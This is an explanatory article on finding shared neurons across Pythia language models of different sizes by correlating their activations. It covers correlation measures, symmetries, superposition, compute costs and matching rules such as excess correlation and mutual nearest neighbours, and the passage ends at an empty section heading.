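# Finding shared neurons in language models of different sizes by correlating their activations

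## Neurons, model families and what it would mean to share a neuron

Neuron matching compares two language models by looking for pairs of internal units (neurons), one from each model, that respond alike. A researcher runs both models on the same text, records how strongly each neuron responds at every point, and finds the pairs whose responses rise and fall together. A close match suggests that two separate training runs produced the same neuron. Matching across sizes compares a small and a large model built to the same recipe. People can examine the few thousand neurons in a small model with some care, but not the hundreds of thousands in a large one, so it would help if a finding about a neuron in the small model carried over to a neuron in the large one.

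### From text to neurons

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries. The models used in neuron matching are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which works on each position separately.

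The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write its output as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the hidden state at one position. The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ maps it to a longer vector, the hidden layer, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}$ shifts each entry by a learned constant. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the original length. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, $\sigma$ is the GELU, $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero.

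A neuron is one entry of that longer list, and its activation is the number that stands there after $\sigma$ has acted:

$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

Row $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$, written $\mathbf{w}_j$, determines which hidden states excite the neuron, and column $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ determines what the neuron adds to the hidden state when it is active. Some neurons are easy to describe. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found one in a GPT-2 model that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. No one has found such a description for most neurons. But every neuron, described or not, produces one activation per token, so a million tokens of text give a million activations for each neuron, and matching uses only these activations.

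### Pythia, a family built for comparison

A model family is a set of models that a developer releases together, with the same design, tokenizer and training recipe but different widths and depths. The research group EleutherAI designed the Pythia family for studying questions about model size. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on the same text in the same order. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English-language data. All eight use a tokenizer made specifically for the Pile.

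EleutherAI later added two smaller sizes, 14M and 31M, with the same tokenizer and training setup. The model card for *Pythia-14M-deduped* lists the layers and widths of all ten sizes. In every size, the hidden layer of the feed-forward block is four times as wide as the hidden state (512 against 128 in the 14M model's configuration), so the neuron counts can be calculated from the listed layers and widths.

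| Model | Layers | Width of hidden state | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 512 | 3,072 |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 1,024 | 6,144 |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
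| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 20,480 | 737,280 |

Model size in this table reflects both width and depth. The three smallest models all have six layers and differ only in width, while the step from 70M to 410M changes both. Depth does not always increase with size, since the 1.0B model has fewer layers than the 410M one. Biderman and colleagues also trained each of their eight model sizes twice, once on the full Pile and once on a version without near-duplicate documents, so comparing two sizes trained on the same data requires taking both models from the same version of the suite.

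Models in a family can also differ in their seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine more runs for each of the five sizes from 14M to 410M, for a total of ten per size. Within this family, one can vary both seed and size only in this range, which runs from 3,072 to 98,304 neurons per model.

Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model, so that agreement between seeds gives a rough ceiling for what to expect under larger changes, such as a change of size. In the PolyPythias runs, though, a new seed changes the starting weights and also the order of the documents and how they are packed into training sequences, whereas models of different sizes in the original suite share the same data order. The card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists extra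 runs of the 160M model that separate the two effects, three varying only the data order and three varying only the starting weights.

### Why neuron 500 is not neuron 500

The obvious way to compare two models would be to go down the list: neuron 1 with neuron 1, neuron 500 with neuron 500. This fails even for two seeds of one model, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which only shuffles the entries of a list. Shuffle the rows of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ and the entries of $\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}$ with $P$, and shuffle the columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ to match. Then

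$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}P^{\top}\sigma(P\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + P\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}})$$

The first step holds because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, so shuffling the entries before or after applying $\sigma$ gives the same result. The second step holds because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives this argument for a network without the constants $\mathbf{b}$, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) includes the constants.

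So the shuffled block computes exactly the same function. Each layer of the 14M model has 512 neurons, which can be ordered in 512! ways, a number with 1,167 digits. Training doesn't favor any one ordering, because the random starting weights are drawn the same way for every slot. If a neuron comes to respond to commas, its slot depends on the random seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) makes the same point about attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block. Even when models share an architecture and training data, a function need not appear at the same index in each.

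Neurons can be reordered within a layer without changing what the model computes. Moving a neuron from layer 2 to layer 5 does change it, so a neuron's layer carries information that its index doesn't. But layer numbers aren't directly comparable between models of different sizes. Layer 5 is close to the output in a six-layer model and near the bottom of a 24-layer one, which is why Trott separates absolute position (always layer 3, say) from relative position (halfway up).

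Finding a neuron's partner in another model therefore requires a search. The 14M model has 3,072 neurons and the 410M model has 98,304, which gives about 302 million possible pairs.

### Why a single neuron might mean something, and why it might not

All this assumes that single neurons are worth comparing, though they are only coordinates of the hidden layer. Without $\sigma$, the choice of coordinates in the feed-forward block would be arbitrary. One could apply any rotation $R$ to the hidden layer and build its inverse into $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$, and the block would compute the same function with each neuron replaced by a linear combination of the old ones.

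The nonlinearity removes that freedom. The ReLU, a simpler $\sigma$, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a layer with two ReLU neurons, inputs of (1, −1) become (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first turns (1, −1) into (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The two results differ, so a rotation generally changes what the layer computes. Shuffling the neurons gives the same result before or after the nonlinearity, and for the ReLU so does multiplying a neuron by a positive constant. Researchers say that the neurons form a *privileged basis* because the architecture itself singles out their axes.

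This is a reason for a model's features to line up with neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "the last token was a comma". Each neuron has its own constant $b_j$ and cut-off, so it can stay near zero until a particular feature appears, whereas a blend of several neurons has no cut-off of its own. This argument shows only that neurons *can* be natural units, not that trained models use them that way. Gurnee and colleagues check this as part of their measurements by comparing real neurons with random blends of neurons.

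The main reason for doubt is superposition. A model may represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, in sets that overlap. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) write in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that some neurons look relatively monosemantic, responding to one coherent feature, while superposition predicts that others will be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated ones.

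A toy case shows how this affects matching. Suppose a model has four neurons and six features, and each feature activates a different one of the six possible pairs of neurons. Every neuron then responds to three unrelated features, but the pattern across all four still identifies which feature is present, as long as features rarely occur together. Make a second model by swapping the pairs assigned to two features that have no neuron in common. It represents the same six features and distinguishes them just as well, but none of its neurons responds to the same three features as any neuron in the first model. The closest matches share two of the three. A search for matching neurons would therefore find only a weak partial resemblance between the models, even though they represent the same features. One response is to train networks called sparse autoencoders to separate these mixtures.

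### Four things that two models can have in common

Saying that two models "learned the same thing" can mean several things, and Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels of what they call universality. Two models may have the same *outputs*, making the same predictions for a given text. They may use the same *algorithm*, reaching those outputs through the same steps, though two transformers can also learn to sort strings in different ways. They may hold the same *information*, such as a token's position in the text, even if they represent it in different forms. Or they may have the same *individual units*, where a component in one model has a counterpart in the other that does the same specialised job. Gurnee and colleagues add that each kind of similarity is usually a matter of degree.

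Whether two models count as the same depends on the level at which they are compared, as the Pythia seeds show. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the outputs of different seeds of the same size on two multiple-choice science tests and found only moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also compared the information in the models' hidden states by training small classifiers to read linguistic properties such as part of speech from them, and found that the representations were similar across seeds. Trott studied one kind of component, attention heads that attend to the previous token, in four model sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. These heads emerged roughly 1,000 steps into training in every seed, but their place in the network varied a good deal more than their timing. None of these results shows whether the seeds share neurons.

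Neuron matching tests only the last level, and only for one kind of unit. A matched pair shows that two neurons have similar activations on the text in question. It doesn't show whether the earlier layers computed those activations in the same way, or what the later layers do with them. A missing match is even weaker evidence, as the toy case shows. Dravid and colleagues warn against treating matched neurons as a full account of what models share, because models may also share computation in attention heads, in circuits (groups of components that work together) or in directions that don't line up with any single neuron.

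### What hangs on the answer

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, and they study one model at a time. A researcher who finds a neuron or a circuit in GPT-2 would like to draw conclusions about language models in general. Trott argues that the field has no clear principles for when such generalisation is justified.

The 12B Pythia model has 240 times as many neurons as the 14M one, too many for anyone to inspect by hand. If neurons recur across sizes, a label worked out in a small model becomes a hypothesis about a specific neuron in a large one, and testing that hypothesis takes far less work than finding a label from scratch. Gurnee and colleagues mention a more ambitious version, a "periodic table" of circuits that researchers could consult when interpreting a new model. They also say that if the details differ in every model,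 it makes little sense to put much manual labour into them, and the effort would be better spent on automated methods that track higher-level representations. They found that only 1 to 5% of neurons recur across seeds by their criterion, which suggests such a table would be sparse, but the neurons that do recur are usually ones a person can interpret.

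## Measuring agreement between two neurons on the same text

To match neurons, researchers generally use the Pearson correlation, a single number for how closely two neurons' activations agree over a whole text. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues applied it to recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. They trained several models for the same task on different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. Gurnee and colleagues use the same formula for transformers, as do Dravid and colleagues.

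Let $u_t$ and $v_t$ be the activations of two neurons at position $t$, out of $T$ positions. Their correlation is

$$r(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{u_t-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_t-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $\mu$ is a neuron's mean activation over the $T$ positions and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Each fraction measures how far a neuron is from its own average, in units of its own typical spread. The product is positive when both neurons are above average or both are below, and $r$ is the mean of these products. It ranges from −1 to 1.

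Suppose a neuron has activations $a = (0,0,3,0,0,2,0,0)$ over eight tokens. A second neuron, with activations $2a+1 = (1,1,7,1,1,5,1,1)$, has different values but the same pattern. Subtracting its mean removes the 1 and dividing by its standard deviation removes the 2, so its correlation with $a$ is exactly 1. A third neuron, with activations $c = (0,0,3,0,0,2,0,3)$, matches $a$ except that it also fires on the last token. The mean of the products $a_t c_t$ is 1.625 and the product of the two means is 0.625, so the covariance is 1. Dividing by the product of the standard deviations, 1.11 and 1.32, gives a correlation of 0.68.

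This number is also called normalized cross-correlation at zero lag, a term from signal processing. To find the delay between two signals, engineers replace $v_t$ with $v_{t+k}$ and compute the correlation at each shift $k$, called the lag. Neuron matching uses only $k=0$. If a neuron always fires one token later than $a$, its correlation with $a$ is −0.32 at lag zero and 1 at lag one. A search over lags would therefore pair a neuron that fires on commas with one that fires on the token after a comma. These neurons have different functions, because a neuron changes the hidden state only at the position where it fires.

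### What affects the score

A neuron's scale often makes no difference to the model, so it is useful that the score doesn't depend on it. If a neuron's activations double and its column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ halves, the neuron adds the same vector to the hidden state. An offset often makes no difference either, because adding 1 to every activation adds one fixed vector to the block's output, which the constant $\mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$ can cancel.

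Correlation depends on sign. The neuron $-a$ has a correlation of −1 with $a$, so a search for the highest correlation would rank it last. Such a search misses little in GPT-2 and Pythia. Their activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron with large positive activations can't have a negated copy in another model. Neurons that seldom fire also can't have strongly negative correlations with each other. If two neurons each fire at constant strength on 1% of tokens, and never on the same token, their correlation is only about −0.01.

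Large activations affect the correlation far more than small ones. When $a$ is correlated with itself, the two tokens on which it fires contribute 76% of the total and the other six contribute 24%. The imbalance grows in longer texts. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 50 on one token in a thousand and unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the other 999. Their correlation is about 0.71, nearly all of it from one token. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons they call universal have this kind of distribution. Before the nonlinearity, these neurons' values are usually negative and occasionally very positive, while other neurons' values roughly follow a bell curve.

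For neurons that fire rarely and at constant strength, the formula reduces to a count of shared firings. If $u$ fires $n_u$ times, $v$ fires $n_v$ times and they fire together $n_{uv}$ times, then

$$r \approx \frac{n_{uv}}{\sqrt{n_u\,n_v}}$$

Correlation is limited when one neuron is broader than the other, which matters when the models differ in size. Suppose a small model has a neuron that fires on computer code, and a larger model has a neuron that fires only on one programming language, which makes up a quarter of those tokens. The broad neuron fires every time the narrow one does, yet their correlation is only about 0.5.

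A score of 0.5 can also arise in another way. Dravid and colleagues model a matched neuron as a signal shared by both models plus interference peculiar to its own model. If $s_u$ and $s_v$ are the ratios of signal variance to interference variance in the two neurons, and the two kinds of interference are unrelated, then

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s_u)(1+1/s_v)}}$$

When signal and interference are equally strong in both neurons, $r$ is 0.5. If the larger model's neuron instead has nine times as much signal as interference, and the smaller model's neuron is unchanged, $r$ rises to 0.67. Even if the larger model's neuron had no interference, $r$ would reach only 0.71, because the smaller model's neuron still has some. So a middling correlation could mean that one neuron is more specific than its partner, or that one or both also respond to unrelated things. Telling these cases apart requires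 looking at the text on which the neurons fire.

### Other ways to compare two neurons

The table compares the eight-token neuron $a$ with five others using five measures. Absolute correlation is $r$ without its sign. Cosine similarity uses the activations without subtracting their means. Rank correlation replaces each activation with its rank, from smallest to largest, then applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. The last column counts how many of their two highest-activation tokens the neurons share.

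| Neuron compared with $a$ | Correlation | Absolute correlation | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top two shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2a+1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2 |
| $c = (0,0,3,0,0,2,0,3)$ | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1 |
| $-a$ | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| $(0,0,30,0,0,2,0,0)$ | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2 |
| $(0,2,0,0,3,0,0,0)$ | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.00 | −0.33 | 0 |

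Cosine similarity is misleading when activations have a large offset. Adding 10 to every activation of $a$ and of the neuron in the last row raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.99, although they still fire on different tokens. Their correlation stays at −0.32.

Unlike Pearson correlation, rank correlation isn't distorted by a single huge value, as the fourth row shows, but it gives a lot of weight to the order of activations near zero. For the two neurons that share one large spike in a thousand tokens, the expected rank correlation is about 0.003, while the Pearson correlation is 0.71. When a neuron is silent on most tokens, the order of its near-zero activations is little evidence of what it detects.

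The measures can disagree on real activations too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the units of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block using only a few active units at a time. It measures how well a neuron's activation predicts whether a transcoder unit fires, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One pair has an AUC of 0.9997 but a rank correlation of 0.86, so the neuron's activation predicts almost perfectly whether the unit fires, but predicts less well how strongly it fires.

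Comparing the top-activating examples is the easiest check for a person to make, but it uses very little of the data. Suppose two neurons both fire on the same 100,000 commas in 10 million tokens, with an average strength of 5 and independent noise of 0.5. Their correlation is about 0.99, but their lists of 20 strongest examples will most likely have none in common, because noise determines which commas rank highest. Two neurons can also share their strongest examples and differ everywhere else. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder units when judged by their strongest activations, but clearly harder when the examples came from the whole range. A neuron's top 20 examples can therefore leave out other things it responds to, which still affect the correlation.

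### Where to read the activation

Gurnee and colleagues and Dravid and colleagues read each neuron after the nonlinearity $\sigma$. Reading it before $\sigma$ can give a different score. For example, two neurons might have inputs to $\sigma$ of $(-4,-1,3,-2,-3,2,-1,-4)$ and $(-1,-4,3,-3,-1,2,-4,-2)$, which match on the two tokens where they are positive and have little in common elsewhere. The correlation between these inputs is 0.62. After a GELU, which maps all the negative values close to zero, the correlation is above 0.99. Reading after $\sigma$ is the natural choice for matching, because $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ acts on those values, so differences among strongly negative inputs barely affect the rest of the model.

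Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen2.5, have gated feed-forward blocks, which leave more than one quantity to read. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation of one such neuron as

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Swish is a smooth function much like the GELU. The first factor acts as a gate, so the activation is near zero when this factor is. The second factor can be positive or negative, and so can the activation. One could correlate the gate, the second factor or their product. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the product, which the output weights multiply, making it the closest equivalent of an ordinary neuron's activation.

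The sign of the product is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and the neuron's output weights leaves its effect on the model unchanged, because the activation changes sign and the output weights change it back. The scale is arbitrary too. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying the second factor by a constant and dividing the output weights by it leaves the block's output the same. Scale does not affect correlation, but a reversed sign turns a correlation of 1 into −1. Training starts from random weights that are equally likely to produce either sign, so about half of the exact counterparts between two gated models should be reversed, and a search for the highest signed correlation would miss them.

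Absolute correlation would also find pairs of neurons that are negatively correlated, but it still treats each neuron as one unit. A gated neuron can respond to one thing with strong positive activations and to another with strong negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski split each neuron by sign and count it as two features. They show that strong activations of either sign are selective for a single direction in the hidden state, and that the directions for the two signs are roughly at right angles. If the positive half of a gated neuron matches an ordinary neuron perfectly, and its negative half is just as strong but fires on other, equally rare tokens, the correlation between the two whole neurons is only about 0.71.

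This affects how to interpret the counts for Qwen2.5 in the study by Dravid and colleagues. They define a neuron using the formula for an ungated block and don't specify which quantity they read in Qwen2.5's gated blocks. If they read the product, their signed correlation would miss reversed counterparts and the counts would be too low. If they read only the gate, they would avoid this problem, because reversing $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ doesn't affect the gate, but they would leave out half of what determines the activation. Anyone reusing the Qwen2.5 counts should first check the released code to see which quantity was used. Comparisons within the Pythia family don't have this problem, since Pythia's blocks have no gates.

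### Computing billions of correlations

Pairing each of the 36,864 neurons in Pythia-160M with each of the 98,304 in Pythia-410M gives about 3.6 billion pairs. Each pair requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a sample of 10 million tokens takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> multiply-adds. Storing both models' activations on that sample would also take 2.7 terabytes at two bytes per number.

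Dravid and colleagues go through the text once to find each neuron's mean and variance, which they use to standardise its activations. They then take a block of neurons from each model and multiply the two matrices of standardised activations, which gives the correlation of every pair across the two blocks. For each neuron, they keep only the best partners found so far, so they never have to store the full table of correlations. For two models with 2 million neurons each, that table would take up 16 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

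Dravid and colleagues used Nvidia A100 chips, each of which can do at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> multiply-adds per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, one chip would finish the multiplications for the 160M and 410M models in about four minutes. Actual runs are slower. They report about 30 minutes on eight A100s for two models of around 100 million parameters, and about 24 hours for two of around 30 billion. In the smaller runs, running the models and moving data probably take most of the time. In the largest runs, the multiplications take a bigger share, at least a fifth, because their number grows with the product of the two neuron counts.

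The number of neuron pairs is the product of the two models' neuron counts, so correlating a very small model's neurons with a very large one's takes relatively little compute. Pythia-14M and Pythia-12B give about 2.3 billion pairs, fewer than Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M do. Running the 12B model on 10 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> multiply-adds, around five times as many as computing all the correlations.

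### What the text must contain

Both models have to process the same text, cut into the same passages, because a neuron's activation can depend on everything that comes before the current token. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a token's absolute position in the passage, and the activations of these neurons would change if one model's passages began a few tokens later. Models with different tokenizers need an extra step to line up their positions. Dravid and colleagues tested how much the alignment matters by shuffling one model's positions at random, which leaves every neuron with the same activations in a different order. After the shuffle, only about 20 to 100 pairs of neurons were still each other's best match.

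The sample has to be large enough that unrelated neurons are unlikely to correlate strongly by chance. With 1,000 tokens, the correlation between two unrelated neurons with bell-shaped activations typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, but the highest correlation among 98,304 unrelated partners would be about 0.14. With 10 million tokens, that highest correlation would be only about 0.001. Neurons that rarely fire need much more text than these figures suggest. Suppose a neuron fires once in 1,000 tokens, and the other model has 1,000 neurons that also fire once each, at random. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them fires on the same token, giving a correlation close to 1 by chance.

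Dravid and colleagues tested the effect of sample size on Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, a model of similar size from another family. They drew samples of between 10<sup>3</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup> tokens from the Pile's validation data and compared the matched neurons from each sample with those from the next smaller one. The set of matched neurons became more stable as the samples grew. For their main runs, Dravid and colleagues chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and computation, while Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million. The test covered only one pair of models, from different families, so a small and a large Pythia model might need a different amount of text. A stable set could also be incomplete, because neurons for subjects missing from every sample would never show up.

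If a neuron responds to a subject that never appears in the sample, its activations stay close to zero throughout. If they are exactly constant, $\sigma_u$ is zero and the correlation is undefined. If they vary slightly, dividing by a tiny $\sigma_u$ scales those variations up to the same size as any other neuron's, and the neuron's best match depends on fluctuations that have little to do with the subject. A subject that comes up once in 100 million tokens has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million. If larger models have more neurons for rare subjects, a sample large enough for comparing two small models could miss many of the neurons that two large models share.

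The mix of subjects in the sample can also change the score of neurons that do fire. Suppose a neuron in a small model fires on certain code tokens and equally often on certain French words, while a neuron in a larger model fires only on the code tokens. Their correlation is 1 on a sample of code alone, but about 0.71 on a sample that contains both code and French. In the Pile sample that Dravid and colleagues sorted by subject, 46% of tokens are formal or scientific text, 34% general prose, 12% code, 4% conversation and 3% mathematics, so a neuron's response to scientific text has more chances to affect its score than its response to mathematics.

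Dravid and colleagues tested a change of this kind in image models by matching neurons between two models on real images, then again on images generated by a diffusion model. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set gave about 93% as many matches as the real one, and the overlap between the two sets of matches was about 0.8 (1 would mean identical sets). They report no similar test for language models, so it isn't clear how far their text results depend on the Pile's mix of text.

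## Deciding which pairs count as matches

Correlating the activations of two models gives a number for every pair of neurons, and researchers then need a rule for which pairs count as matches. They use different rules, and even a pair with a correlation of 0.79 can be a match under one rule but not under another. The invented correlations below, between three neurons in a small model and five in a larger one, show how this happens.

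| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| s2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| s3 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Neuron s1 has two close partners, L1 and L2. Both s2 and s3 correlate best with L3, though not strongly, and L5 has no close partner.

### Best partners

The simplest rule pairs each neuron with whichever neuron in the other model correlates with it most. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, applied it to four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They call it semi-matching, a term from graph theory, because every neuron in one model gets exactly one partner, while a neuron in the other model can be the partner of several neurons or none. Starting from the small model, the rule gives s1–L1, s2–L3 and s3–L3. Starting from the large model, it gives L1–s1,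 L2–s1, L3–s3, L4–s2 and L5–s1, even though the correlation between L5 and s1 is only 0.12.

Two overlapping teams brought the rule to language in 2018. Dalvi and colleagues took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in any other model. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, used two versions. If $\rho_{ij}^{m,m'}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of model $m$ and neuron $j$ of model $m'$, they are

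$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(i)=\max_{m'\neq m,\;j}\bigl|\rho_{ij}^{m,m'}\bigr|,\qquad \mathrm{MinCorr}(i)=\min_{m'\neq m}\,\max_{j}\bigl|\rho_{ij}^{m,m'}\bigr|$$

MaxCorr is high if at least one other model has a neuron that correlates strongly with the given neuron. MinCorr takes the neuron's strongest correlation in each of the other models and keeps the weakest of these, so it is high only if every model has a strongly correlated neuron. Both ignore the sign of the correlation, unlike the score of Dalvi and colleagues. Ignoring the sign mattered in these recurrent networks, whose activations can be positive or negative. For a neuron that tracked verb tense in an English–Arabic model, the strongest correlations in the three English–French models were −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48.

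Neither team set a cut-off. They used the scores to rank neurons, then tested the ranking by switching neurons off. Bau and colleagues studied a layer of 500 neurons in an English–Spanish model. Switching off the 50 top-ranked neurons lowered the model's BLEU, a translation-quality score out of 100, by 15 to 20 points, while switching off the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. The ranking therefore identifies neurons that the model relies on, but it doesn't show how far down the list the shared neurons go.

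Counting matches requires a cut-off. Suppose a neuron counts as matched if its correlation with its best partner is at least 0.5. In the small model, only s1 has a match (L1), which is one neuron in three. In the large model, L1 and L2 both match s1, which is two neurons in five. The rule therefore needs to specify which model's neurons are being matched to the other's.

The highest of many noisy correlations also tends to be an overestimate, because picking the highest favors correlations that noise has raised. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) deals with this by choosing partners on one part of the data and measuring their correlations on another.

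### The rotated baseline

A correlation of 0.5 means less if almost any combination of neurons in the other model would have achieved 0.4. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline. Take neuron $i$ of a reference model, and $n$ other models. Let $c_m(i)$ be the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$, and $b_m(i)$ its highest correlation with any entry in a randomly rotated copy of model $m$. The excess correlation is the average difference between the two:

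$$\mathrm{Excess}(i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\bigl(c_m(i)-b_m(i)\bigr)$$

To make the rotated copy, they multiply the activations of each layer by a square matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. The rows of a large matrix like this are nearly perpendicular, so it acts roughly as a rotation, apart from a change of scale that doesn't affect correlation. The result is a set of random blends of all the neurons in the layer, which together carry the same information as the neurons. If the neurons' axes were no different from random directions, neuron $i$ would correlate about as well with its best match among the blends as with its best match among the neurons, and its excess correlation would be close to zero.

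Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation, averaged over four other seeds, is above 0.5, though they write that there is "no principled threshold". This is stricter than requiring a correlation above 0.5, because the baseline subtracted from it, the neuron's best correlation with the blends, is normally above zero. If the baseline is 0.25 for each of the three small neurons, their excess correlations are 0.57, 0.16 and 0.19, and only s1 passes. If the baseline is 0.35, s1's excess correlation is 0.47 and none of them pass.

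Averaging over models could in principle hide a neuron that has a close match in two models and none in the others, but this seems to be rare. Each neuron in GPT2-medium has a best correlation with each of the other models. The gap between the highest and lowest of these was 0.049 on average, and 0.105 for the universal neurons.

The baseline also helps when the models differ in size. A larger model has more candidate neurons, which by itself makes a high best correlation more likely. The rotated copy has just as many, so subtracting its best correlation removes at least part of that effect. The rule is still not symmetric, since it lists universal neurons in the reference model, and several of them can have the same partner.

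### Mutual nearest neighbours

A pair can instead be required to be best in both directions. For models $A$ and $B$, the accepted pairs are

$$\mathcal{R}(A,B)=\{(u,v):\; v\in \mathrm{NN}_k(u;B)\ \text{ and }\ u\in \mathrm{NN}_k(v;A)\}$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(u;B)$ is the set of the $k$ neurons in $B$ that correlate most with $u$. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, used this rule to find common units in eight vision models, among them image generators, classifiers and models that had learned without labels. They ran a generator and the other models on the same 1,600 generated images, correlated the units over all positions in all images, and kept a pair if each unit was among the other's five nearest. A unit of the generator counted as common to the whole group if it had such a partner in every other model.

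The team required mutual neighbours because earlier work on matching image patches had shown that two points are most likely to be each other's nearest neighbour when they come from the same distribution. One-sided pairs are more often noise. Several units still responded to the same thing, such as edges or faces, so the team also matched the generator with itself and grouped units that were mutual neighbours there, which typically left about 50 concepts.

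In their 2026 study, Dravid and colleagues tightened the rule to $k=1$, which makes the matching one-to-one. In the example, the rule accepts s1–L1 and s3–L3. The correlation for s3–L3 is only 0.44, but neither neuron has a better partner. The rule rejects s1–L2, despite its correlation of 0.79, because s1 correlates slightly better with L1. Neuron s2 goes unmatched because its best partner is L3, whose best partner is s3.

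Cases like the rejection of L2 are common because real models have many near-duplicate neurons. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Suppose that two models each have 105 such neurons, and that the correlations between the two groups differ only by independent noise. The formula given below for random tables then predicts about 53 mutual pairs, and which neurons are paired depends only on the noise. An excess-correlation rule could accept all 105. The rejected neurons needn't be redundant. Gurnee and colleagues compared the weights of near-duplicate neurons and found very few literal copies. They take this as evidence that near-duplicates respond alike to common inputs but differently to rarer ones, or that each computes the same feature with its own errors, which average out.

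### Assigning all the neurons at once

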